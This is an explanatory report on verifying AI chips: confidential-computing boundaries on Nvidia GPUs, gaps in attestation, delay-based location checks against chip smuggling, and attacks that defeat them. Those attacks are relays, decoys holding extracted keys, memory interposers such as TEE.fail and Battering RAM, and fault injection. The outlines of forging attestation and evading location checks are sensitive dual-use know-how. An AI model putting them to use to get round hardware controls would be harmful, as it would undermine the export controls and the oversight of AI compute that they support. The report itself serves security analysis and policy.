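The hardware boundary of such a server includes the processor, the virtual machine's encrypted memory, the GPU and its memory, and the encrypted traffic between the processor and GPU. It does not include the circuit board that carries this traffic.

Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode lets one confidential virtual machine use all eight GPUs of a Hopper server, but Gu and colleagues report that traffic between those GPUs remains unencrypted for speed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic.

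Much of what an AI service depends on lies outside the boundary:

- The hypervisor, the host's operating system and the baseboard management controller.
- Disks and network cards. Software in the virtual machine has to encrypt anything it stores or sends.
- Other servers. The trillion-weight model described earlier needs at least four, so a checker would need reports from all of them, and the operator would have to protect the traffic between them separately.
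- Prompt logs, company databases and any tools that the model uses on other machines.
- Electricity and cooling.
- Attackers who open a chip or insert an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a processor and its memory. Chip makers exclude these attacks from their guarantees.

Nvidia is extending this boundary. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a third generation of the technology for Rubin chips. A related change, called trusted I/O, would let an approved GPU read a virtual machine's private memory directly, without the staging buffer. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained initial support for part of this in February 2026, with more to follow.

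### Does Nvidia's design hold up?

A report can show that a GPU is in confidential mode, but not that the mode works as intended. Nvidia publishes only part of the design, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of it from patents, open-source code and experiments. They tested a single H100, first published their results in 2025, and reported every problem they found to Nvidia.

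In one experiment, Gu and colleagues tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the host. They read the whole 16-megabyte range, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned data. Nvidia has not documented what all of these locations do, and the researchers ask the company to explain why each one needs to stay visible.

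They also examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Data path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Encrypted contents, but readable headers; an attacker could reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted contents, but the time taken can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents; an attacker can see when a fault occurs, at low risk |
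| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Encrypted contents; some pointers and signals used during set-up lack protection |
| Erasing memory after use | Signed but readable commands; an attacker could tamper with the signal that erasing has finished |
| Programs and their data | Unknown, because Nvidia's software for this path is closed |

The most concrete problem is with command headers. One unencrypted table holds the addresses of all the command queues, and its first entry is its own address. An attacker who controls the host can therefore find the table by searching memory for a location that contains its own address. The attacker can then change the markers for which command each side reads next. The commands themselves stay encrypted, so the attacker can disrupt their order but cannot read or write them.

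None of these findings let the researchers read model weights or users' data. This is only partly reassuring, because weights and user data travel along the last path in the table, where the researchers could see which keys the software requested but not how it used them. They could only describe what Nvidia ought to be doing on that path. Their results may also not apply to Blackwell, which they did not test.

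### What does it cost?

Owners will leave confidential mode switched off if it slows their machines too much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each workload once with confidential mode on and once with it off, and changed nothing else.

| Workload | Slowdown |
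|---|---|
| One GPU, updated software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, long replies | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long replies | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, short replies | About 14% |
| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The slowdown from encryption comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, while the GPU's calculations take almost no extra time. Each time the processor submits work to the GPU, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds. One popular serving program submitted work about 185 times for every step of generating text, which added just over 2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of submissions once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the time per step from 2.41 times the time without confidential mode to 1.04 times.

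The slowdown of 34–39% has a related cause. Serving software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the software waits for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all the delay by moving the copying to a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. This fix was not yet standard in the serving programs they tested, so an operator who turns on confidential mode without it may see the larger slowdown.

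Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced their bandwidth by roughly 10–18%, and software cannot remove this loss. It matters most when GPUs exchange a lot of data, as they do in training and when a model first processes a prompt. The overall percentage slowdown is smaller for long replies because the delay from processing the prompt is spread over more tokens.

Loading a model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid give speeds between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second for protected transfers to the GPU, against about 52 without protection. Filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory would therefore take roughly 18 to 52 seconds instead of about 4. This delay occurs only at start-up if the weights then stay on the GPU.

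NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a similar overall figure, 98% of normal performance. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so independent tests would be useful. Asad and Grunseid's study also did not measure how long attestation takes or whether the protection is secure. Still, the figures are good evidence that confidential computing is fast enough for serving models on current hardware. The case for training is less clear, because a 10–13% slowdown on a large training run could be expensive.

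### What does a valid report leave open?

A report does not include the machine's location, so a server in Frankfurt that receives a nonce can forward it to a genuine machine in another country and return that machine's report. Rezabek and colleagues describe attacks that combine valid reports from several machines and present them as one. A nonce does not prevent this, because the operator can forward it to every machine involved. The attested program can put its own public key in the report, and the customer can then encrypt data so that only that program, and not the forwarding server, can read it. The customer still does not know where the program is running.

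The report also doesn't show who has physical access to the machine. A server in a guarded data centre and the same model in a garage can produce equally valid reports, unless the building's operator adds its own signature. This matters because someone with physical access could extract the chip's signing key and use it to forge reports.

A matching hash also shows only which program started, not whether that program does anything harmful. If the approved version of a serving program sends users' prompts to an advertiser, it will pass every check. Publishing the source code helps if anyone can compile it and get a file with the same hash. Outsiders can then read the code and confirm that the server runs it. Even code written in good faith may contain a bug that an attacker exploits after start-up. The registers may not change then, because they record what the machine loads.

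Standard reports do not cover the model either unless someone arranges to measure it. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system that takes this measurement on Intel TDX and an H100. It hashes the inputs and outputs of a task, such as fine-tuning or a chat session, and adds the hashes to the signed report. A customer could then check that a reply came from a particular model without seeing the weights.

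Training data was harder to measure, because large datasets do not fit in protected memory and training programs read the records in random order. The register formula would give a different value for each order, so the researchers used a multiset hash, which gives the same result for the same records in any order. The system added less than 11% to the time of common operations. It can prove which model and data an operator used, but someone still has to test whether the model is safe.

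Finally, a report covers only the machine that produced it. An operator with ten servers can pass every check on nine of them and run something else on the tenth. If the operator received the model's weights encrypted, and the owner releases the key only to attested software, the tenth server cannot load readable weights. This does not work against a developer that holds its own weights unencrypted, because it can copy them to any machine. To find the tenth server, the checker needs other information, such as sales records or the building's electricity use.

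## How can a distant party check where a chip is?

Attestation reports leave out location, so a checker needs another way to measure where a chip is. The most developed proposal is to time the chip's replies to messages from landmark servers in known places, a method the Chip Security Act would accept. Researchers first worked on this method for uses such as online gambling, video streaming and cloud storage. Brass and Aarne applied it to AI chips in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

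### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

A more familiar approach would be to put a GPS receiver beside the chip. GPS is accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions, but in a data centre, metal and radio interference can block the faint signals from the satellites. The owner could run a cable to an antenna on the roof, but the checker would then depend on the owner's antenna. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, and a cheap transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites one research team that built such a transmitter for about $200, and another, at the University of Texas, that steered an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting it. An owner who controls the server's software may not need a transmitter, because the software could report false coordinates.

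Newer satellite services are harder to imitate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Galileo, the European system, which offers signals that a receiver can authenticate. An owner could still record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another. Detecting this might require a secure clock near the chip, and the owner would still have to install an antenna.

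Looking up the chip's internet address is cheaper but easier to fool. The address shows only where the traffic joins the public internet, so a proxy server in Singapore gives a chip in Shanghai a Singaporean address. IAPS considers GPS and address lookup probably adequate for owners such as large US technology companies, which have little to gain from cheating and a lot to lose if caught, but smugglers have much more to gain.

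### Calculating distance from delay

In the delay method, a landmark server sends the chip a nonce, as in attestation. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time (RTT). The signal has to cover the distance twice, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × RTT / 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds (ms), so the signal had at most 4 ms for each direction. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per ms, so a chip connected by fibre is within 800 km of the landmark. This limit assumes that nobody replaced a long stretch of fibre with a radio or laser link, which carries signals through the air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms. Nothing travels faster than that, so even with such a link the chip is certainly within 1,200 km.

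Ordinary internet traffic is slower than either speed because it takes detours and waits in queues. In *CPV* (2015), Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot cite an approximation of four-ninths of the speed of light, about 133 km per ms. This figure helps estimate how far away a chip probably is, but an owner with a good connection can easily send data faster.

| Assumed signal speed | Limit for an 8 ms reply | What could make the limit wrong |
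|---|---|---|
| 300 km per ms (light in a vacuum) | 1,200 km | Nothing, if the reply is genuine |
| 200 km per ms (light in fibre) | 800 km | A radio or laser link along much of the route |
| 133 km per ms (typical internet traffic) | About 530 km | An unusually direct cable |

The landmark can time both the request and the reply with its own clock, so the checker does not have to trust the chip's clock. Ordinary internet pings are not protected by a nonce and a signature, and *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) showed that a dishonest machine can make them seem faster than they were.

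Any time the chip spends signing also counts as travel time. If signing takes 5 ms, the fibre limit grows by 500 km. The checker could subtract the usual signing time, but a chip that signed faster than usual would seem closer than it is. Cryptographers avoid this problem by timing only a quick exchange of random bits and having the device sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

Most AI accelerators cannot run such an exchange by themselves. An unsigned document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, describes a design in which the server's main processor communicates with the landmarks and passes on messages signed by the GPU. The processor must not be able to copy the GPU's key, because it could then answer without the GPU.

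### Combining several landmarks

A single reply puts the chip somewhere inside a circle around the landmark. A second landmark adds another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

Suppose the landmark that received the 8 ms reply is 1,200 km from a second landmark, which receives a reply after 5 ms. At fibre speed, the chip is within 800 km of the first and 500 km of the second. Circles with these radii around the landmarks overlap in a lens-shaped area about 100 km wide and 480 km long, which a third landmark could shorten. If the checker makes the more cautious assumption that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the radii grow to 1,200 km and 750 km, and the overlap widens to 750 km.

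Sometimes the circles do not overlap. If the second reply took only 3 ms, the chip would have to be within 300 km of that landmark and 800 km of the other, which is impossible when they are 1,200 km apart. One of the landmarks may have a faulty clock or a wrong address in the records. Two machines may be answering with the same key, or part of the signal's route may have been faster than fibre. The contradiction gives the checker a reason to investigate, though it does not identify the cause.

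An attacker could also take over the landmarks, which are ordinary servers. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Some newer methods still work when a fraction of the landmarks give false results. Landmarks inside a restricted country would give more precise measurements of chips there, but that country's agents could get physical access to them.

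### Why delay can prove only that a chip is near

The owner can add delay by holding back a reply or sending it on a longer route, but cannot remove the time the signal needs to travel. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow reply could come from a distant chip or from one in the next building with a bad connection.

The landmarks therefore have to be near where the chips are supposed to be. A slow reply to a landmark in Shanghai cannot show that a chip is outside China, because a chip in Shanghai could also reply slowly. A landmark in Singapore can show that a chip is in or near Singapore if the reply is fast enough. IAPS proposes setting a maximum reply time and treating any slower chip as possibly being in a restricted country. A smuggler gains nothing by adding delay under this rule, because it only makes the chip fail the test.

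Systems that report a single point are easier to fool. Some report the centre of the area where the circles overlap, and an attacker can move that centre by delaying replies to chosen landmarks. IAPS cites a 2010 test in which attackers moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Added delay makes the circles larger, so the true position stays inside the overlap. A checker who tests whether the whole overlap lies in permitted territory would not be fooled by the moving centre.

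In *CPV*, Abdou and colleagues designed a test in which added delay usually counts against a dishonest device. Three servers form a triangle around the place where the device is supposed to be, and lines from the device to the three corners create three smaller triangles. If the device is inside the large triangle, the smaller areas add up to the large one, and if it is outside, they add up to more. Extra delay makes the lines seem longer and so tends to increase the total.

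In experiments with machines in the United States and Canada, the test rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97%) from devices more than 200 km from their claimed locations. That is good enough to catch people who use a proxy to watch foreign television. But each triangle covered at least as much area as a circle about 400 km in radius, so the test would be too coarse for a data centre near a restricted border.

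### False alarms and the number of landmarks

IAPS illustrates the delay method with measured times between real data centres. In its example, the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has an average one-way delay of 4.665 ms, so at fibre speed it is within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A chip resold to a company in Shanghai has a one-way delay of 24.24 ms, so it could be up to 4,848 km away. The checker cannot rule out China and should investigate.

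The result for Tokyo depends on the assumed speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same delay allows a distance of about 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the test could not rule it out, and the honest owner in Tokyo would fail. Based on a moderate amount of experimentation with real delays, IAPS expects the vacuum limit to cause false alarms often, perhaps in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this example.

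Slow routes cause many of these failures. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, about nine times as far away. A message from Moscow to New York may travel 11,050 km through several European cities, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km.

Repeated measurements can remove most of the effect of temporary congestion. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends that each landmark take about 20 measurements and use the shortest, and that checkers flag a chip only after suspicious results over several hours or days. But if a data centre's only connection takes a detour, every measurement will be slow. The checker then needs a closer landmark, preferably one connected directly to the data centre's internet provider.

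Another remedy is calibration, in which landmarks at known positions send messages to each other to establish which distances usually go with which delays. The unsigned design would use a curve that sets a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the observed distances falling below it. These limits can be much tighter than the fibre limit where the local network is slow.

Calibration assumes that the chip's owner uses the same slow network as everyone else. A smuggler could instead lease dark fibre, unused cable available for private traffic. Its signals avoid detours and queues, so a chip could be farther away than the calibrated curve allows. IAPS estimates that a dark fibre connection between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. The operator of a large cluster of smuggled chips could afford that. Dark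 fibre still cannot carry signals faster than about 200 km per ms, so the fibre limit holds. Using the fibre limit with a nearby landmark therefore seems safer for catching smugglers than using a calibrated curve with a distant one.

The landmark may have to be very close to the chip. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply in less than 1 ms if signals travel at fibre speed, or less than 0.67 ms if they travel at vacuum speed, including any time for signing. Sites close to restricted countries are therefore the hardest to check, even with an ideal connection.

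The number of landmarks needed depends on what the checker wants to know. IAPS thinks several dozen at most would probably be enough to show that chips worldwide are outside restricted countries. Regions far from China and Russia, such as South America and Africa, would need only a few each. In East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and eastern Europe, each landmark might cover one major city or a small region. Locating a chip to within about 100 km takes more landmarks. The unsigned design cites studies that did this with 80 in Europe and 450 in the United States.

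The cost is probably manageable in either case. IAPS estimates less than $1 million to set up the system and run it for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher estimate of up to $1 million to develop firmware and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They still consider this low compared with the profits of the major chip makers.

The rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 showed that existing chips can support location checks. Avellar and Grunewald give no distances or error rates for it, so it provides little evidence on how often honest owners would fail a check. Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

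Even a reliable version would work only after someone installs a chip and connects it to a network, so it would not detect a smuggler diverting chips from a warehouse. Firewalls also normally block the landmarks' messages, so owners have to change their network settings to let them through. A registry of chips and their expected locations would show which chips should be responding.

### Relays and decoys

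A smuggler could attempt a relay attack by leaving a computer at the approved site to pass messages to and from a chip somewhere else. Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Singapore but has moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. The computer in Singapore receives the landmark's challenge, forwards it to Shanghai and returns the chip's signed answer. The signature is valid, but the extra journey adds at least 38 ms at fibre speed, and about 25 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the landmark in Singapore requires an answer within 8 ms, the relayed answer arrives too late.

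If the smuggler has extracted the chip's secret key and copied it to the decoy computer in Singapore, the decoy can sign the challenge itself and reply on time. The landmark identifies the chip only by its key, so it cannot distinguish the decoy from the chip. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the delay method will work only if chip owners cannot read the keys in their chips, and an owner with specialised equipment may be able to.

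If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to extract the key from each one. A single cheap computer holding those keys could then respond in place of many chips. Security would therefore depend mainly on how the cost of extracting a key compares with the value of a smuggled chip. More landmarks would not help, because the decoy computer really is where the chips are supposed to be.

### Identifying a chip by its physical quirks

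Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to identify a chip without a secret key. Both rely on tiny manufacturing differences, unique to each chip, that affect how fast signals move through it. Software can measure these effects. An owner can copy a key to another computer, but copying the physical chip would be far harder.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) identifies a GPU by the order in which its many parallel processing units reach a shared counter. In each round of the test, the units try to read the counter and increase it by one, so the number each unit reads is its place in the order. The order varies from one GPU to another, and the results of many rounds together form a fingerprint.

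A fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so Tee and Happel start each test with a seed, a number that determines which part of each unit is used in a round and how long it waits before joining the race. A different seed gives a different fingerprint on the same GPU. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the test with many secret seeds and store the results. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply, and compare the new fingerprint with the stored one.

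To test the idea, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the program on each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. With a single run, they identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3–99.5%). When they used the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy rose to 100% (98.5–100%).

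This is good evidence that GPUs of the same model differ measurably, but weaker evidence that the method could recognise a decoy. Every fingerprint in the test came from one of the 24 recorded GPUs, and the program only had to pick the closest match. A landmark would also have to reject fingerprints from unknown chips and forgeries, which requires a threshold for how close a match must be. That threshold may be difficult to set, because repeated runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot. Tee and Happel also say that the stability of fingerprints after transport, restarts and temperature changes still needs testing.

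Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark measures this time plus the signal's travel time. Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time varies. A 1% variation would be 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 km each way at fibre speed, which is farther than from Tokyo to Beijing. To keep the uncertainty below 100 km, the running time would have to be predictable to within 1 ms, or about one part in 2,900.

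An owner could also try to shorten the test deliberately, by overclocking the chip (running it faster than its normal speed) or by using a more efficient version of the program. Every 1% saved would again allow the chip to be 2,900 km farther away. A fast signed reply would not solve this, because a decoy with the extracted key could send it while the real chip computed the fingerprint far away.

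A landmark that checks a chip once a week for five years needs stored records for about 260 unused seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, preparing these records would take around 1 hour and 40 minutes per chip. The seeds would have to stay secret during those years, because an owner who learned them could collect the right answers in advance and give them to a decoy.

The method also works only if nobody can simulate a particular GPU quickly and accurately enough to produce its fingerprint. Tee and Happel have not shown this, and they developed the program largely by trial and error because the details of the GPU are proprietary. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who has defeated the known ones may still face a new one. This could make cheating harder, but each new program would need its own records, made before the chips were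 sold, or a later chance to test chips whose identity is certain.

### Topology certificates

A customer who rents a GPU may want to check its location without the manufacturer's help. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a method that needs only an ordinary customer's access. A program measures how long each processing unit takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory, which produces a map that reflects the chip's layout. The program then combines a summary of the map with location measurements in a small certificate. Hashes protect both, and others can check the certificate without a GPU.

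Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. On one of them, an RTX 5090, the map barely changed during six hours of heavy use. The maps also differed between types of chip. Nvidia's older V100 has a single memory area, while the B200's processing units form two groups of 74, and each group reads more slowly from the other half of the chip. A provider that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would struggle to hide the swap.

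Alpay and Alpay's evidence for identifying individual chips is less complete. The program always distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, but these are different products with different numbers of processing units. They did not compare two GPUs of the same model, and rely on earlier research for the claim that individual chips can be identified. Tee and Happel's results make that claim more plausible, though they come from a different test.

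To check location, Alpay and Alpay mostly used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices with published positions. They calculated the maximum distance from each device, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, and looked for the area where the resulting circles all overlap. They also tested a set of false locations, or "decoys", to see whether the measurements would rule them out.

| | Earlier run | V100 | B200 |
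|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks with a measured time | 30 | 167 | 169 |
| Radius of the smallest circle | 3,168 km | 298 km | 79 km |
| False locations wrongly accepted | Reykjavik | None of 11 | None of 11 |

The measurements placed the V100 within 270 km of its declared site and the B200 within 44 km. The B200's range was narrower because one landmark was close enough to receive a reply in 0.79 ms, whereas the nearest reliable landmark to the V100 was farther away. In the earlier run, even the tightest distance limit was so loose that a machine declared to be in Sofia could also have been in Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay could rule out Reykjavik only from other network records, such as which company operated the connection.

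One of the B200's 169 landmarks reported a time that was physically impossible for its listed position, probably because its operator had registered the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it contradicted the other 168. Discarding landmarks this way works when most of them report true times and are correctly listed, but if the checker relies on a public network, someone could add false landmarks to it.

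Ruling out all 11 false locations is only modest evidence that the method works. The list for the earlier run consists mainly of cities thousands of kilometres from Sofia, such as Sydney, Tokyo and New York. A harder test would use cities just across a border. The small circle around the B200 is stronger evidence. Even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, its radius would grow only from 79 km to about 119 km.

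A more serious weakness is that the landmarks timed replies from an open network port on the host computer, not from the GPU. The fingerprint came from a separate program on the GPU. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents relay attacks because a proxy cannot reproduce the GPU's map. In the set-up they tested, however, a proxy at the declared site could answer the timed messages quickly itself and get a genuine fingerprint by forwarding the program to a GPU in another country.

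To prevent this, a landmark would have to time a reply that only the GPU can produce. A full scan of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, so a 1% variation in that time would hide around 2,500 km of distance, nearly as much as with Tee and Happel's method. Researchers would need a fingerprint that a GPU can compute in a few milliseconds, or one whose running time hardly varies.

Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host can also refuse to run the program or cut the power, and they recommend using the manufacturer's attestation where available. Their certificate could help a customer notice that a provider has supplied the wrong type of GPU or named the wrong region. It would offer much less protection against a smuggler willing to build a relay.

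## What can someone with physical access do to a protected machine?

Remote attestation and timed location checks both fail if an owner can extract a chip's signing key. How hard that is depends on how long the owner has with the machine and what equipment they have. Some attacks take a few minutes with the case open. Others require attaching a circuit to the wires between the processor and its memory, and the most demanding attacks act on the chip itself.

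### A few minutes with an open case

Anyone standing beside an open server can unplug it, take a disk or swap a part. A stolen disk is of little use if its contents are encrypted and the key is elsewhere. Tampering with a memory module can achieve more. Each module has a small chip that reports its capacity to the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the BadRAM attack of 2024, in which researchers altered this chip so that it reported twice the real capacity. Two addresses then led to the same storage cell, so an attacker could reach protected data through the address that was not protected. Intel and AMD have since released software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on BadRAM.

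A visitor could also use those minutes to fit an interposer between a memory module and its slot. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) quotes a description of one such attack as taking three minutes. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, so a visitor without a password would need help from someone with administrative access.

According to KU Leuven, an attacker could gain access through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance. The university also warns that its researchers' 2025 attack leaves no trace.

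### Why encrypted memory still leaks

A TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor for memory, so an interposer captures only encrypted data, called ciphertext. On current servers, the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends on the data, the address and a key that stays the same while the protected program runs, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

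In this example with invented codes, a program stores the answer to a question in memory:

| Address | Data | What the interposer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | YES | 7F3 |
| 10 | NO | B21 |
| 10 | YES | 7F3 |
| 24 | YES | 0C8 |

An observer without the key can tell that the first and third answers match. If the observer can also get the program to store a known YES at address 10, the observer learns that 7F3 at that address means YES. With enough known values, the observer can compile a dictionary and read secrets without breaking the encryption.

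This is enough to steal a signing key. In the signature method that Intel's attestation uses, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k* for each signature and publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the message and *d* is the private key, they satisfy

s × k = h + r × d

where only the remainder after division by a fixed large number counts. Everyone can know *r*, *s* and *h*, so anyone who learns *k* can calculate *d*. Suppose the fixed number is 101, *h* is 20, *r* is 15 and *s* is 34, and an attacker learns that *k* is 8. Then 34 × 8 = 272, which leaves a remainder of 70. Subtracting 20 gives 50, and the only private key below 101 that leaves 50 when multiplied by 15 is 37.

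Real values of *k* are far too large to guess, but the signing program handles *k* in short pieces. Each piece selects one entry from a table in memory. If a piece has 4 bits, the table has 16 entries, and an attacker with a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts can see which one the program used. A 256-bit *k* would take 64 look-ups. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this approach to recover an Intel attestation key from a single signature.

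Chip makers adopted deterministic encryption to protect more memory. Intel's first TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. The version for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, so the same data looked different each time it was written. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server version dropped this feature as Intel raised the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

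The server version also does not check that data read from memory is what the processor last wrote there. An attacker can therefore save old ciphertext and put it back later, and the processor will decrypt it without detecting the replacement.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Three research projects published in 2025 exploited these weaknesses. WireTap and TEE.fail came from overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

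| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Records traffic | Redirects traffic | Records traffic |
| Cost of equipment | About $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Stole the key that signs SGX reports | Read and changed SGX memory; falsified AMD reports | Stole the key that certifies Intel's report-signing keys; stole a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |

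Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* compares the two DDR4 attacks. The WireTap researchers slowed the memory so that an affordable recording instrument could keep up, then built a dictionary like the one above.

Battering RAM exploited the missing check on returned data. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the tests that Intel and AMD introduced after BadRAM. It then makes two addresses point to the same storage cell. On Intel machines, the researchers captured a protected program's ciphertext and replayed it into a protected program of their own, where the processor decrypted it. On AMD machines, they recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while starting one with a backdoor. AMD's security processor then signed a report that described the altered machine as genuine.

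TEE.fail mattered more for AI servers than the earlier DDR4 attacks did, because Nvidia's confidential mode is commonly paired with TDX or SEV-SNP on recent processors. When only the DDR4 attacks were known, Keysight noted that they did not directly apply to TDX or to DDR5 hardware. Chuang and colleagues then showed that TEE.fail worked against both, in tests on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

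Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at around $170,000. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, was included in that work and showed how to watch which memory addresses a protected program used. The TEE.fail team spent less than $1,000 by buying outdated instruments second-hand. The Battering RAM team has published everything needed to build its interposer, SecurityWeek reports, so an attacker would not have to repeat the research.

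The attack uses cheap equipment but also requires administrative access to the server. A TDX server spreads its data over at least 16 memory channels, and the TEE.fail interposer monitors only one. The researchers had to modify the operating system to move the data they wanted onto that channel. They also had to force the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its internal cache, and to control the protected program's progress so that their recordings lined up with it. A technician with a few minutes and no password could not do this alone, but the server's owner can, because the owner has physical and administrative access and enough time.

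### Forged reports and a borrowed GPU

Every Intel processor has a certification key that authenticates the keys used to sign its attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a server that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. They could then create signing keys and produce valid reports for software running anywhere, even without a TEE. A customer would not detect the forgery by checking the certificates back to Intel.

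The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running two applications without protection, one of which was an interface to a language model. The checker needs reports from both the processor and the GPU. The researchers forged the processor's report and took the GPU's report from a genuine Nvidia GPU in a different computer. This works because a GPU's report does not by itself prove which server the GPU is attached to. The checker normally relies on attested software in the virtual machine to request the report from that machine's own GPU. Once an attacker can forge the processor's report, the checker can no longer verify that this software is running.

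The consequences would be serious for a developer that sends encrypted weights to rented servers and releases the key after checking both reports, because the servers' owner could then copy the weights.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked working services. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month, could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. On Secret, a blockchain that keeps its contracts confidential, every participating server holds the same master key inside SGX. The researchers obtained this key by attacking one server and did not need to forge a report. An AI company that stored one decryption key for its weights on a thousand servers would have the same weakness, since an attacker could take the key from whichever server was least guarded.

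An attestation key belongs to a single processor, but Keysight points out that stealing one through a physical attack can undermine trust in every SGX server, because a checker cannot tell whether a report comes from a compromised key. This applies to checkers that accept any genuine Intel processor. A checker that accepts only processors on its own list is exposed only if an attacker gains physical access to one of them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel's certificate still ties a stolen key to the identifier of the chip it came from.

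These attacks did not extract a GPU's own key. TEE.fail would therefore not defeat a location check that depends on the GPU's signature, but it would defeat one that accepted the server processor's signature instead.

### Attacks on the chip itself

Encryption that never produced the same ciphertext twice would stop the dictionary attacks, but a determined owner could still attack the processor that holds the keys. One method is fault injection, which disturbs a chip's power supply or clock at a precise moment to cause an error. If the error occurs while the chip is checking a signature, the chip may accept software it should reject.

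Shen and Qin describe a 2021 demonstration of this on AMD's Secure Processor, a small separate processor that signs attestation reports and manages encryption keys. The attackers interfered with its voltage during start-up, loaded their own firmware and extracted the secrets behind its attestation keys. The method worked on three generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3. In 2023 some of the same researchers used similar techniques against TPMs built into AMD's consumer processors. A forged TPM record would undermine measured boot, just as a forged TDX report undermines a virtual machine's protection.

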